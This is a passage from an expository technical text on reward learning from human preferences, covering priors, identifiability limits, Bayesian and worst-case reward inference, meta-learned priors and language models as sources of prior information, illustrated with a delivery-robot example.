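A reward with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero however many answers people give, because zero times any likelihood is zero. For example, a designer might rule out every reward under which slowness is good. If the robot then works on a ward where patients are asleep and the staff want it to move past slowly, the posterior will concentrate on whichever remaining reward best fits the staff's answers, and can give that reward a probability close to one even though it is wrong.

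### Priors hidden in the method

Many methods state no prior and return a single reward. We can often interpret this reward as the most probable one under some prior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate:

$$R_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_R \big[\log P(D \mid R) + \log P(R)\big].$$

A penalty on the squared size of the weights has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) uses a Gaussian prior explicitly, which turns the search for a reward into a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that most non-Bayesian algorithms for learning a reward from demonstrations are equivalent to MAP estimation, with different priors and different measures of how well a reward fits the expert's behaviour.

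Changing the penalty can therefore change the task. In the previous section's example, where each extra minute came with two extra wet metres, the answers determined only that $w_{\text{time}} + 2w_{\text{wet}} = -3$. The squared penalty gave −0.6 for time and −1.2 for wet floor. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, gives 0 for time and −1.5 for wet floor. With those weights, the robot would be indifferent between a four-minute dry route and a six-minute one.

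A feature list is a stricter prior, because it gives zero probability to any reward that depends on anything not on the list. The inputs to a neural network can do the same. If the network receives only the robot's current position and action, it can't represent a reward for returning by the corridor the robot came from.

The optimiser can also act as a prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that popular methods choose among the feasible rewards rather arbitrarily. Some maximise a margin between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives, while others leave the choice to the optimisation algorithm. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss moves the weights only along the feature differences in the data. Comparisons of A, B and C therefore leave the parcel weight at its starting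 value. If that value is close to zero, the learned reward for a parcel will be too small to justify a four-minute trip.

Stating the prior openly makes it easier to check, although researchers don't always check it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the prior lets designers add domain knowledge, but leaves the effects of alternative priors to future work.

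### Why simplicity is not enough

Designers who distrust their own assumptions might prefer a general-purpose prior that favours simple explanations, a formal version of Occam's razor. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that such a prior fails if the learner must also work out how irrational the person is.

They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ turns the reward $R$ into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's policy. Answering a comparison is also behaviour, so the argument applies to rankings too.

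Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ completely, so further observation can't help. Every reward still fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The learner can't limit its possible loss either. Everitt and colleagues proved earlier that, whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

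A simplicity prior does not rule out such contrived planners. It gives a pair less weight when the shortest computer program that generates it is longer. The following pairs all fit, and the first three have short programs once we have one for $\pi$.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$ | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
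| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | Avoid whatever the person does |
| The true planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The negative of the true reward | The opposite of what the person wants |

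Given a program for any fitting pair, we can get a program for $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than $\pi$, and the first three pairs are close to the minimum complexity. The fourth pair adds only two minus signs to the true pair, so it is about as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann then need the true pair to be more complex than the first three, which they only conjecture, with informal support. The true pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. This suggests that a reasonable pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

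The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The true pair can be very complex and still be the simplest explanation of human behaviour, because that behaviour is complex too. If the shortest program for $\pi$ works by planning imperfectly towards a reward, the first three pairs contain that program and are slightly longer than the true pair. This objection is weaker against the reversed pair, because which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language. If the two minus signs take ten bits and each extra bit halves the prior, the true pair is favoured by about 1,000 to 1, but in a language that describes goals as costs to minimise, the reversed pair could be shorter.

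Other measures of simplicity don't clearly help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time does not solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone also fails, because each of the first three planner-reward pairs has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts this and looks for minimal ones. It first adds structure to how the person plans across different tasks, which rules out some contrived planners. A person who minimises the negative of the true reward would still fit, so it also assumes that the person's planning is close to optimal. (A later section considers language models as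 a source of normative assumptions.)

Information about how a person reaches a decision could help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites but lead to the same call. An observer who knew the algorithm in her head and what its variables meant could tell which goal she had.

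Ordinary reward learning avoids the impossibility result by assuming the planner. A Bradley–Terry model with positive $\beta$, for example, rules out judges who ignore the reward or prefer worse trajectories. This may be a bad assumption. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy can be worse than skipping inference and keeping the prior. If the learner models the bias correctly, however, an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, because the irrational person may act differently under rewards that would all lead a rational person to do the same thing.

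Designers can also put a prior on the planner instead of assuming a particular one. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for demonstrations, with a joint prior over the reward and the expert's internal model of the environment. If several combinations of reward and model predict the same behaviour, only the prior can distinguish between them, as with the parcels and the wet floor.

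### What a full posterior reveals

A single fitted reward doesn't show how much the plausible rewards differ. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, an extension of T-REX that keeps the whole posterior over rewards and works on Atari games. A neural network first learns 64 features of the screen, partly from the rankings and partly from tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next state. The method then freezes these features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them.

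To sample from the posterior, the method repeatedly makes a small random change to the weights. It always accepts a change that raises the product of the likelihood and the prior, and accepts other changes with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. Each step requires only the feature totals of each ranked trajectory, so a laptop can generate 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The prior requires the weight vector to have length 1 and the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return.

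Brown and colleagues used the samples to predict the returns of several policies. The table shows three of them for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The mean is the average predicted return, and 95% of the samples predict a return above the lower bound. The first set of predictions uses rankings of 12 mediocre games. The second set also uses one game from each of the last two policies, ranked above and below the original 12 respectively.

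| Agent | True score | First mean | First lower bound | Second mean | Second lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four partly trained agents | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

The first mean made doing nothing look better than playing moderately well. The lower bounds corrected that but made the best agent look by far the riskiest. The best of the 12 games scored only 32, so the rankings gave little evidence on whether hitting the upper bricks was good or bad. The best agent's low bound reflected this missing knowledge, which two more rankings supplied.

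In another game, Beam Rider, the lower bound did identify a bad policy. An agent that did nothing survived for 99,994 steps and had the highest mean of the five policies tested, at 102.5, but its lower bound was −1,557. The prior may have contributed to the high mean because it requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return. This favours rewards that are positive on average, and an agent can collect more of these by playing for longer.

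### Averaging or guarding against the worst

The robot still has to choose one way to act, and one option is to maximise the average return over the posterior. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this means planning with the average weights. In three of five Atari games, agents trained on the average reward scored higher than those trained on the most probable reward. The largest relative difference was in the racing game Enduro, where agents trained on the average reward scored 488 and those trained on the most probable reward scored 135.

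Another option is to guard against the worst reward in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the choice $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}} L(R, x),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the feasible set and $L(R, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $R$ is the true reward. They use this rule because they assume only that the true reward is in the set, without giving its members probabilities.

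An example from the first version of their paper shows how the two approaches differ. A driver who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50, and the learner has to predict the driver's speed on a day with time to spare. Under one feasible reward the driver still does 100, and under the other the driver slows to 50. The worst-case rule predicts 75, which is off by 25 under either reward. If nine drivers in ten slow down when they have time, predicting 50 gives an average error of only 5, although it is off by 50 for the tenth driver. Even a rough prior would help here, because predicting 50 has a lower average error than predicting 75 whenever most drivers slow down.

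Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that any feasible reward allows, $M$ and $m$, and returns their midpoint, $(M + m)/2$, which has a worst-case error of $(M - m)/2$. In a small simulation with one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't determine which policy was better. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

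The worst-case rule can be far too cautious when the feasible set contains absurd rewards. Suppose the parcel weight could be anything from −10 to 10, and the robot must either deliver by route A or stay in the depot. With a penalty of one point per minute, delivering is worth between −14 and 6. Staying could fall short of the better choice by at most 6 points, while delivering could fall short by 14, so under the rule the robot stays. If it could choose at random, it would deliver on 30% of runs. A designer who assigns a probability of 99% to a weight of 10 and 1% to −10 would expect 5.8 points from delivering and send the robot out.

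Averaging is reasonable when the robot makes many similar decisions, can recover from its mistakes, and has a prior based on experience. Guarding against the worst case makes more sense when one mistake could be irreversible and nobody can defend a set of probabilities. This approach still needs believable limits on the reward, however. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward is between 0 and 1, which is a strict prior.

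Both approaches also depend on how each candidate reward is scaled or shifted, which doesn't affect error-free rankings. Multiplying one candidate reward by 100 lets it dominate the average, and subtracting 100 from all its returns makes it the worst case for every policy. Measuring the loss against the best policy for each reward, as in the depot example, removes the effect of shifting but not of scaling.

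There are also options in between. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study language-model training in which several reward models score each answer. They combine the scores $r$ using

$$\tilde{r} = -T \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/T}\big].$$

As $T$ grows, $\tilde{r}$ approaches the average score, and as $T$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If eight models give an answer 5 points and two give it −5, the average is 3. The formula gives 2.0 when $T = 10$ and −3.4 when $T = 1$.

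Hahami and colleagues expect averaging the reward models' scores to be enough when training keeps the language model close to its starting point, and taking the lowest score to suit cases where the reward could be arbitrarily wrong. Both methods need the spread of scores to reflect how wrong the models might be. Suppose designers train ten reward models on rankings of A, B and C, all starting with a parcel weight near zero. All ten will still give parcels almost no weight, so neither the average nor the lowest score will show that nobody was asked how much parcels matter.

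## Can a prior be learned from other tasks and other people?

In the previous section, one answer about wet floors raised the probability that a parcel was worth 30 points, because the designer assumed that the robot worked in a hospital or an office. Designers who have installed robots in forty buildings can check such a link instead of assuming it. If staff there compared runs with different numbers of parcels, their answers show whether people who mind wet floors more also value parcels more. The designers can then use this pattern as a prior for the next building.

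Meta-learning a prior from earlier tasks assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution. Researchers applied this approach to demonstrations in 2018, under the name meta-inverse reinforcement learning, and later to comparisons.

Suppose the weights in the forty buildings lie close to a line. With a penalty of one point per minute, a parcel is worth about $10 + 20z$ points and a wet metre subtracts about $0.5 + z$ points, where $z$ is 0 in a typical office and 1 in a typical hospital. The learner then only has to infer the task parameter $z$ instead of searching all combinations of weights. It does this by Bayes' rule, with a prior that reflects how common each value of $z$ was in the earlier buildings. If the person would rather lose a minute than cross a wet metre, $z$ is probably above 0.5, so a parcel is probably worth more than 20 points.

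The evidence about parcels comes entirely from the other buildings. If staff there had compared only one-parcel routes, pooling their answers would leave the parcel weight just as undetermined. The number of buildings also matters, because a million comparisons from three buildings determine very precisely what those three need but give little evidence about how a fourth might differ.

### A starting point learned from earlier tasks

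Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, store the prior in the starting parameters $\psi$ of a neural network that predicts reward. They find these parameters with a general method called MAML:

1. For each earlier task $i$, start from $\psi$ and take a gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss $L$ for that task's comparisons $D_i$.
2. Adjust $\psi$ to reduce the total loss that remains after those steps, $\sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
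3. In the new task, ask some questions, adapt the reward from $\psi$, and train the robot on it.
4. After each new batch of answers, return to $\psi$ and adapt again using all the answers so far.

The starting point acts as a prior because a few gradient steps can't move the reward far. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, answers about one-parcel routes leave the parcel weight at its starting value, which was learned from the earlier buildings. A neural network can also use the link between floors and parcels, because the same parameters affect its predictions about both.

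Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. They pretrained on ten tasks and tested on six others, computing the preference labels from the true rewards. The number of comparisons ranged from 200 for closing a window to 2,500 for the hardest task, a twentieth of what the earlier method PEBBLE used. PEBBLE, which doesn't use data from other tasks, learned nothing useful from this few comparisons. The pretrained rewards led to success rates near 100% on almost all the tasks.

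However, the method saves labels only on the new task. Pretraining used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, or 1.5 million in total, which a simulator can supply but people can't. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retrained the method on only two or three earlier tasks in most settings, with 100 human labels for each task. It performed poorly throughout, even with 100 more answers about the new task. It was a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to make it perform well, but the result is consistent with the concern about having few earlier tasks.

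Hejna and Sadigh also ran a small test with human answers. One person who knew the benchmarks answered 36 to 100 questions in each of four tasks. Given 64 answers, PEBBLE failed completely at the window-closing task. In the Meta-World tasks, the person found the pretrained method's questions easier, probably because the robot started interacting with objects sooner and its clips were easier to tell apart. In one of the other tasks, three more people gave 48 answers per method, and pretraining helped all four users. Performance declined when a user's answers agreed with the intended reward less than 75% of the time.

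### Ten questions about a small task variable

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes each task with five numbers, again called $z$. During training, the robot learns both a policy that takes $z$ as an input and a model that predicts which of two trajectories someone with task $z$ would prefer. Once the robot has found $z$ for a new task, it already has a policy for that task.

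To find $z$, the method draws candidates from the training tasks and plays a version of twenty questions in which some answers may be wrong. Suppose it can ask ten questions and allows for two wrong answers. After $k$ answers, $e$ of which contradict a candidate, it gives that candidate the weight

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{2-e} \binom{10-k}{\ell}.$$

A candidate's weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could contradict it without its total contradictions exceeding two. With ten answers remaining, every candidate starts with a weight of $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$. After the first answer, a candidate that matches it has a weight of $1 + 9 + 36 = 46$, and one that contradicts it has a weight of $1 + 9 = 10$. Ordinary binary search would discard the second candidate immediately, so a single wrong answer could eliminate the true task.

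The method searches for questions where either answer would remove about half of the total weight, then returns the candidate with the fewest contradictions. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible patterns, and each candidate takes up 56 of them, so the method uses only 18 candidates.

Ren and colleagues tested this on six sets of simulated walking and running tasks, which varied the robot's target direction, speed or location. A simulated judge answered ten questions per task, with 20% of its answers flipped at random. The method outperformed random questions, ordinary binary search and two versions of PEARL, which infers the task with a neural network. Its tolerance for errors mattered only because the errors were unrelated to how hard the comparisons were. When errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, binary search and random questions did about as well, because the comparisons were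 easy and the judge rarely got them wrong. At a 20% error rate, ten answers contain more than two mistakes 32% of the time.

In a test with human answers, participants knew the target direction and compared drawings of the robot's paths. They gave 200 answers in each of three task sets and were wrong 6.2% of the time. The robots did better than they had with the simulated judge, but Ren and colleagues report no baseline for human answers. Two of the three sets also contained only two possible goals, forward and backward, so one correct answer can identify the goal.

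### A prior over people

A prior can also be learned from other people instead of other tasks. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, give the example of a physical therapist and a patient who both ask an AI assistant how to treat back pain. The therapist wants clinical detail and the patient wants plain advice, but neither says so.

Their method, CAPE, starts from complete profiles of earlier users, which record how much each user wants features such as humour or formal definitions. It fits a regression that predicts each preference from the others. For a new user, it then works as follows:

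1. Predict the user's preferences on 15 criteria, with an uncertainty for each.
2. Ask about one criterion, chosen by information gain or a similar rule.
3. Update all the predictions, and repeat until the user has answered five questions.
4. Give the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

For example, CAPE may next ask about formal definitions if a user rejects a conversational tone, or about humour if the user likes that tone. Users state their preference level directly, so an answer can carry more information than a comparison. The same kind of prior would work with rankings.

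The table shows how well the final responses matched users' preferences in four subject areas. A generic response scores 0 and a response written with the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
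| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Most of CAPE's score comes from knowing the average user, and the five questions add only four to six points. Without the learned correlations, scores stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked. Choosing questions adaptively mattered less and saved about one question compared with choosing at random. All the users were simulated, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences are noisier and can change.

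The gains have been smaller with real people. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) model each person's reward as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions and use MAML to learn the starting weights. They tested this on recorded choices between language-model responses by 1,287 people, with about six conversations each. For new users, the method predicted 64.9% of choices correctly, compared with 64.2% for a single reward shared by everyone. Fitting each person's weights without meta-learning did worse than the shared reward, at 63.1%. In a second data set, with 50 comparisons from each new person, the method beat the shared reward by 1.2 points.

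A population model can also be useless on some tasks. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a reward model trained on the whole population chose responses no better than chance on one task, though on another it did better than models trained on individual users.

### How unfamiliar were the test tasks?

The new tasks in these experiments usually come from the same pool as the training tasks. Cai and colleagues split their users at random, so it is unsurprising that their method did equally well on training users and new ones. In one experiment by Hejna and Sadigh, a simulated robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pretraining on ten other speeds, including 1.25 and 1.75, so the test required only interpolation. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trains a transformer to adapt to preferences given as input, and describes the aim as interpolating across pretraining tasks.

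*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses a somewhat harder test. It trains rewards on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall. The held-out task is picking up and placing an object without a wall, which recombines familiar parts. The reward models it compares were about equally accurate on the training tasks, but some transferred better than others.

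Wang and colleagues tested transfer to both a different task and a different robot. Their method compares pairs of clips from the new task with labelled pairs from earlier tasks and copies the labels of similar pairs. With no human answers about the new task, changing the robot reduced performance by only 5 to 15 percentage points. But a method that gets no answers can't learn about an unexpected goal. If one person wanted a door open and another wanted it shut, and the robot began from the same state, the method would have no basis for learning different rewards.

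Average results can also hide people whom the prior doesn't fit. For the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy in the larger data set, Cai and colleagues' method predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly, which is below chance. Bad luck may explain this low figure. If the method's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

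### A warehouse mistaken for a hospital

Suppose a robot's prior contains only the typical office and the typical hospital, with equal probability, but the robot now works in a warehouse. There, each wet metre loses 2 points and a parcel is worth 2. Three times, the person chooses six minutes of delay over six wet metres. Under Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$, each of these answers has a probability of 95% if the robot is in the hospital and 5% if it is in the office. The robot therefore becomes 99.99% sure that it is in a hospital, where a parcel is worth 30 points. It values a four-minute delivery at 26 points, but the delivery actually loses 2.

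The robot has mapped an unfamiliar task to the nearest familiar one, and further questions about floors would only make it more confident. Asking the person to compare the delivery with staying in the depot would reveal the mistake. But the robot predicts from both the office and the hospital that the person will prefer the delivery, so this question has an expected information gain of only 0.001 bits at the start, compared with 0.72 for the question about floors. A learner that relies on its prior will therefore avoid the question that could show the prior is wrong.

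Hejna and Sadigh saw a milder version of this when they tested their method on closing a door. A robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress on the task. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. They cite this as a case where pretraining constrained the reward too much, and expect learning from scratch to work better than adapting when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

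Ren and colleagues restrict their candidates to the training tasks because the policy may behave unpredictably for other values of $z$. This keeps the robot's behaviour familiar, but the method always returns one of those candidates, even if all of them fit badly.

### Detecting a bad fit

Suppose someone does ask the warehouse question, and the person prefers that the robot stay in the depot. This answer is so improbable in a hospital that the robot now favors the office by about 60,000 to 1, which is also wrong. If the office were correct, the four answers together would have a probability of about one in four million. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so the posterior doesn't show that both fit very badly.

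Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, address this by estimating $\beta$ together with the reward. They tested this with demonstrations and physical corrections of a robot arm, not rankings. If no candidate explains what the person does, the estimate of $\beta$ falls. In the warehouse, the best-fitting value is zero for both candidates, so coin flips explain the four answers better than either building does. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops updating its reward and learns a new feature instead if the estimated $\beta$ is below a threshold.

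A low $\beta$ could also mean the person is careless. Repeating a question can help distinguish the two explanations, because a careless person will often change their answer, while someone with an unfamiliar goal should give the same one.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a small mismatch can look like noise. Suppose a walking robot has trained only on targets from due west through north to due east, and the user wants it to go 30° south of east. The closest candidate is east. If the paths being compared differ in random directions, assuming the user wants east gives the wrong answer to one question in six. Ten questions would then produce about 1.7 contradictions on average, so Ren and colleagues' tolerance of two would usually hide the problem.

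Wang and colleagues look for unfamiliar trajectories instead of surprising answers. They train a network to compress and reconstruct the differences between clips from earlier tasks, and give less weight to new pairs whose differences it reconstructs badly. This can detect unfamiliar movements but not unfamiliar goals, because routes through the warehouse may look exactly like routes through the hospital.

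### Falling back on a broader prior

Designers can also reserve some probability for tasks outside the family. Suppose they give 5% to a broad prior that initially treats every pattern of answers as equally likely. After the three answers about floors, the broad prior's share falls to 1.5%, so it barely affects a robot that is in a hospital. After the surprising answer about the depot, the odds favour the broad prior by about 25,000 to 1. The robot then learns the weights with far less help from earlier buildings, so it needs more questions.

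The probability to reserve depends on the number of earlier buildings. If all $n$ of them fitted the family, a simple estimate called Laplace's rule gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ that the next one won't, which is about 2% after forty buildings and 20% after three.

The reserve only helps if someone asks a question whose answer the family predicts incorrectly. Designers should therefore use a question or two to test predictions that every earlier task supports and that would have serious consequences if wrong, such as whether a delivery is worth making at all.

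## Can a language model supply the missing information about a task?

The prior in the previous section came from forty earlier buildings. Designers installing their first robot have no such record, but they can consult a language model, whose training text describes many workplaces. Suppose they give it a description of the robot and an instruction from the building's manager: "Keep off the wet floors if you can. I don't mind waiting a bit."

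A language model can contribute general knowledge, for instance that people who install delivery robots want their parcels delivered. It can interpret the instruction as a large penalty for wet floor and a small one for delay. It can also suggest what to ask the manager next.

Only the model's general knowledge is strictly a prior, because it is available before anyone hears from the manager. The interpreted instruction is extra data about this particular manager, like a ranking. A proposed question changes no probabilities until the manager answers it. Distinguishing these three shows where a conclusion came from. For example, the manager said nothing about parcels, so if the model returns a parcel weight of 10, that number comes only from general knowledge.

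### Language and rankings in one distribution

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, use a language model in all three ways. They score each trajectory on a list of concepts stated in words, such as "safe" or "scenic", and assume that the person's preference function is a weighted sum of those scores. Let $D$ be the person's rankings and $\ell$ everything the person has said. The distribution over weights is then

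$$P(w \mid D, \ell) \;\propto\; P(D \mid w)\,P(\ell \mid w)\,P(w) \;\propto\; P(D \mid w)\,P(w \mid \ell).$$

The Bradley–Terry model supplies $P(D \mid w)$ and the language model supplies $P(w \mid \ell)$. The method works as follows:

1. Prompt the language model several times with the instruction, using some randomness, to get several lists of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$.
2. Give any candidate $w$ a probability that falls with its average distance from those lists, $P(w \mid \ell) \propto \exp\!\big(-\beta_\ell \cdot \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert w - w_i \rVert\big)$.
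3. Sort the possible pairs of trajectories by how uncertain the answer is. Go down the top of the list and ask the first question that the language model judges the person able to answer, given what they have said about earlier questions.
4. Record which trajectory the person prefers, along with any explanation and any remark that the question was hard.
5. Update the distribution with both the ranking and the words, and repeat.

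The term $P(w \mid \ell)$ combines the prior $P(w)$ with the interpretation of the instruction. Designers could separate the two by prompting the language model for weights with and without the instruction, since the ratio of the resulting distributions is proportional to $P(\ell \mid w)$.

The formula in step 2 can also produce confidence that nobody intended. Suppose the language model returns three lists of weights for parcels, minutes and wet metres: $(10, -1, -1)$, $(10, -1, -2)$ and $(10, -1, -3)$. With ordinary Euclidean distance and $\beta_\ell = 1$, the formula favours $(10, -1, -2)$ over $(-10, -1, -2)$ by about 250 million to one. With $\beta_\ell = 0.1$, the odds are about seven to one. The robot's confidence about parcels therefore depends on $\beta_\ell$, which the designers chose.

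Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE on two simulated problems. One is a car route planner that uses OpenStreetMap data and ten concepts. The other, HomeGrid, is a small grid in which a household robot has to respect five concepts, such as not putting bottles on the floor. The instructions came from templates instead of people. For routing, 50 instructions were clear and 50 expressed the same content within everyday conversation. The baseline was Bayesian REX, described earlier, which received the rankings but no language.

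The table shows results after five answers to randomly chosen questions, with conversational instructions. Accuracy is the share of unseen preferences predicted correctly, and extra cost is how much worse the resulting plan is under the true weights.

| Method | Routing accuracy | Routing extra cost | HomeGrid accuracy | HomeGrid extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX, no language | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
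| MAPLE with Mistral-7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with Mistral-Large-2 | 85% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.55 |
| MAPLE with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0.26 | 87% | 1.00 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |

Language helped most when there were few answers. In the routing problem, Bayesian REX's accuracy approached MAPLE's as the number of questions rose towards 30. Language also largely determined the direction of the weights. In routing, the angle between the learned and true weights hardly changed as answers came in. Mahmud and colleagues take this to mean that rankings are better at calibrating the size of the weights than their direction. The rankings therefore did little to correct any error in direction that remained after using language.

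Such errors can lead to much worse plans. In HomeGrid, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate than the baseline, but its plans had nearly three times the extra cost because it inferred badly wrong weights for certain instructions. Accuracy on unseen pairs didn't reveal the problem, as with the spinning robot arm in an earlier section. These are all 2024 models, and newer ones would probably misread fewer instructions. The simulated people were also unusually helpful. In HomeGrid, their explanations named the concept that had most influenced the choice.

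### Marking what is irrelevant

An instruction can also show a learner what to ignore. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language this way to learn from demonstrations instead of rankings. In the paper's task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration that curves around the laptop is consistent with wanting to avoid the laptop, wanting to stay near the person, or preferring curved paths.

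If the user adds "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o works out which of the 19 numbers that describe the state are relevant, here the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. It returns a mask $m$, with $m_j = 1$ if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The learner then adds noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|,$$

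where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise in number $j$. The full loss is the usual loss for demonstrations plus a multiple of this one. The penalty acts as a soft prior. If the mask wrongly marks a number as irrelevant, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still override it, which would be impossible if the learner simply set the masked numbers to zero.

Each simulated user liked, disliked or ignored each of five things, such as closeness to the laptop and the angle of the mug, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward on 40 preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and repeated this with five random seeds. The main baseline received the same instructions and demonstrations but no masks, and it needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match their method. A variant that set masked numbers to zero needed up to 33% more demonstrations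 than their method.

The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. When the robot picked the trajectory with the highest learned reward, its shortfall from the best available trajectory was 44.8% smaller than the baseline's. With perfect masks, it was 59.4% smaller.

Real instructions are often vaguer than "Stay away from the laptop". A person might say only "Stay away" or "Table". In these cases, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. On six simple preferences, the rewrites included the right one 76.4% of the time.

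| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then rewritten | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Rewriting removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones. Removing a relevant number is the worse error, because the learner is then penalized for responding to something the user cares about. Hwang and colleagues trained their rewards on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting, so their results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

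For the delivery robot, a mask would help only if one of the confusable features is irrelevant. In the pairs where each extra minute came with two extra wet metres, the answers determined only that $w_{\text{time}} + 2w_{\text{wet}} = -3$. If the manager doesn't care about time, a mask that removes it leaves a single solution, −1.5 per wet metre. But if the manager cares about both features, a correct mask keeps both and doesn't reduce the ambiguity.

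### Reasons that separate causes from coincidences

Rankings have the same problem, which an earlier section called causal confusion. Suppose a person wants a robot to fetch a box big enough for toys, and always picks a large red box over a small blue one. A learner can fit these choices perfectly by rewarding red. If the person adds "because it's larger", the learner has a way to tell that the choice depended on size rather than colour.

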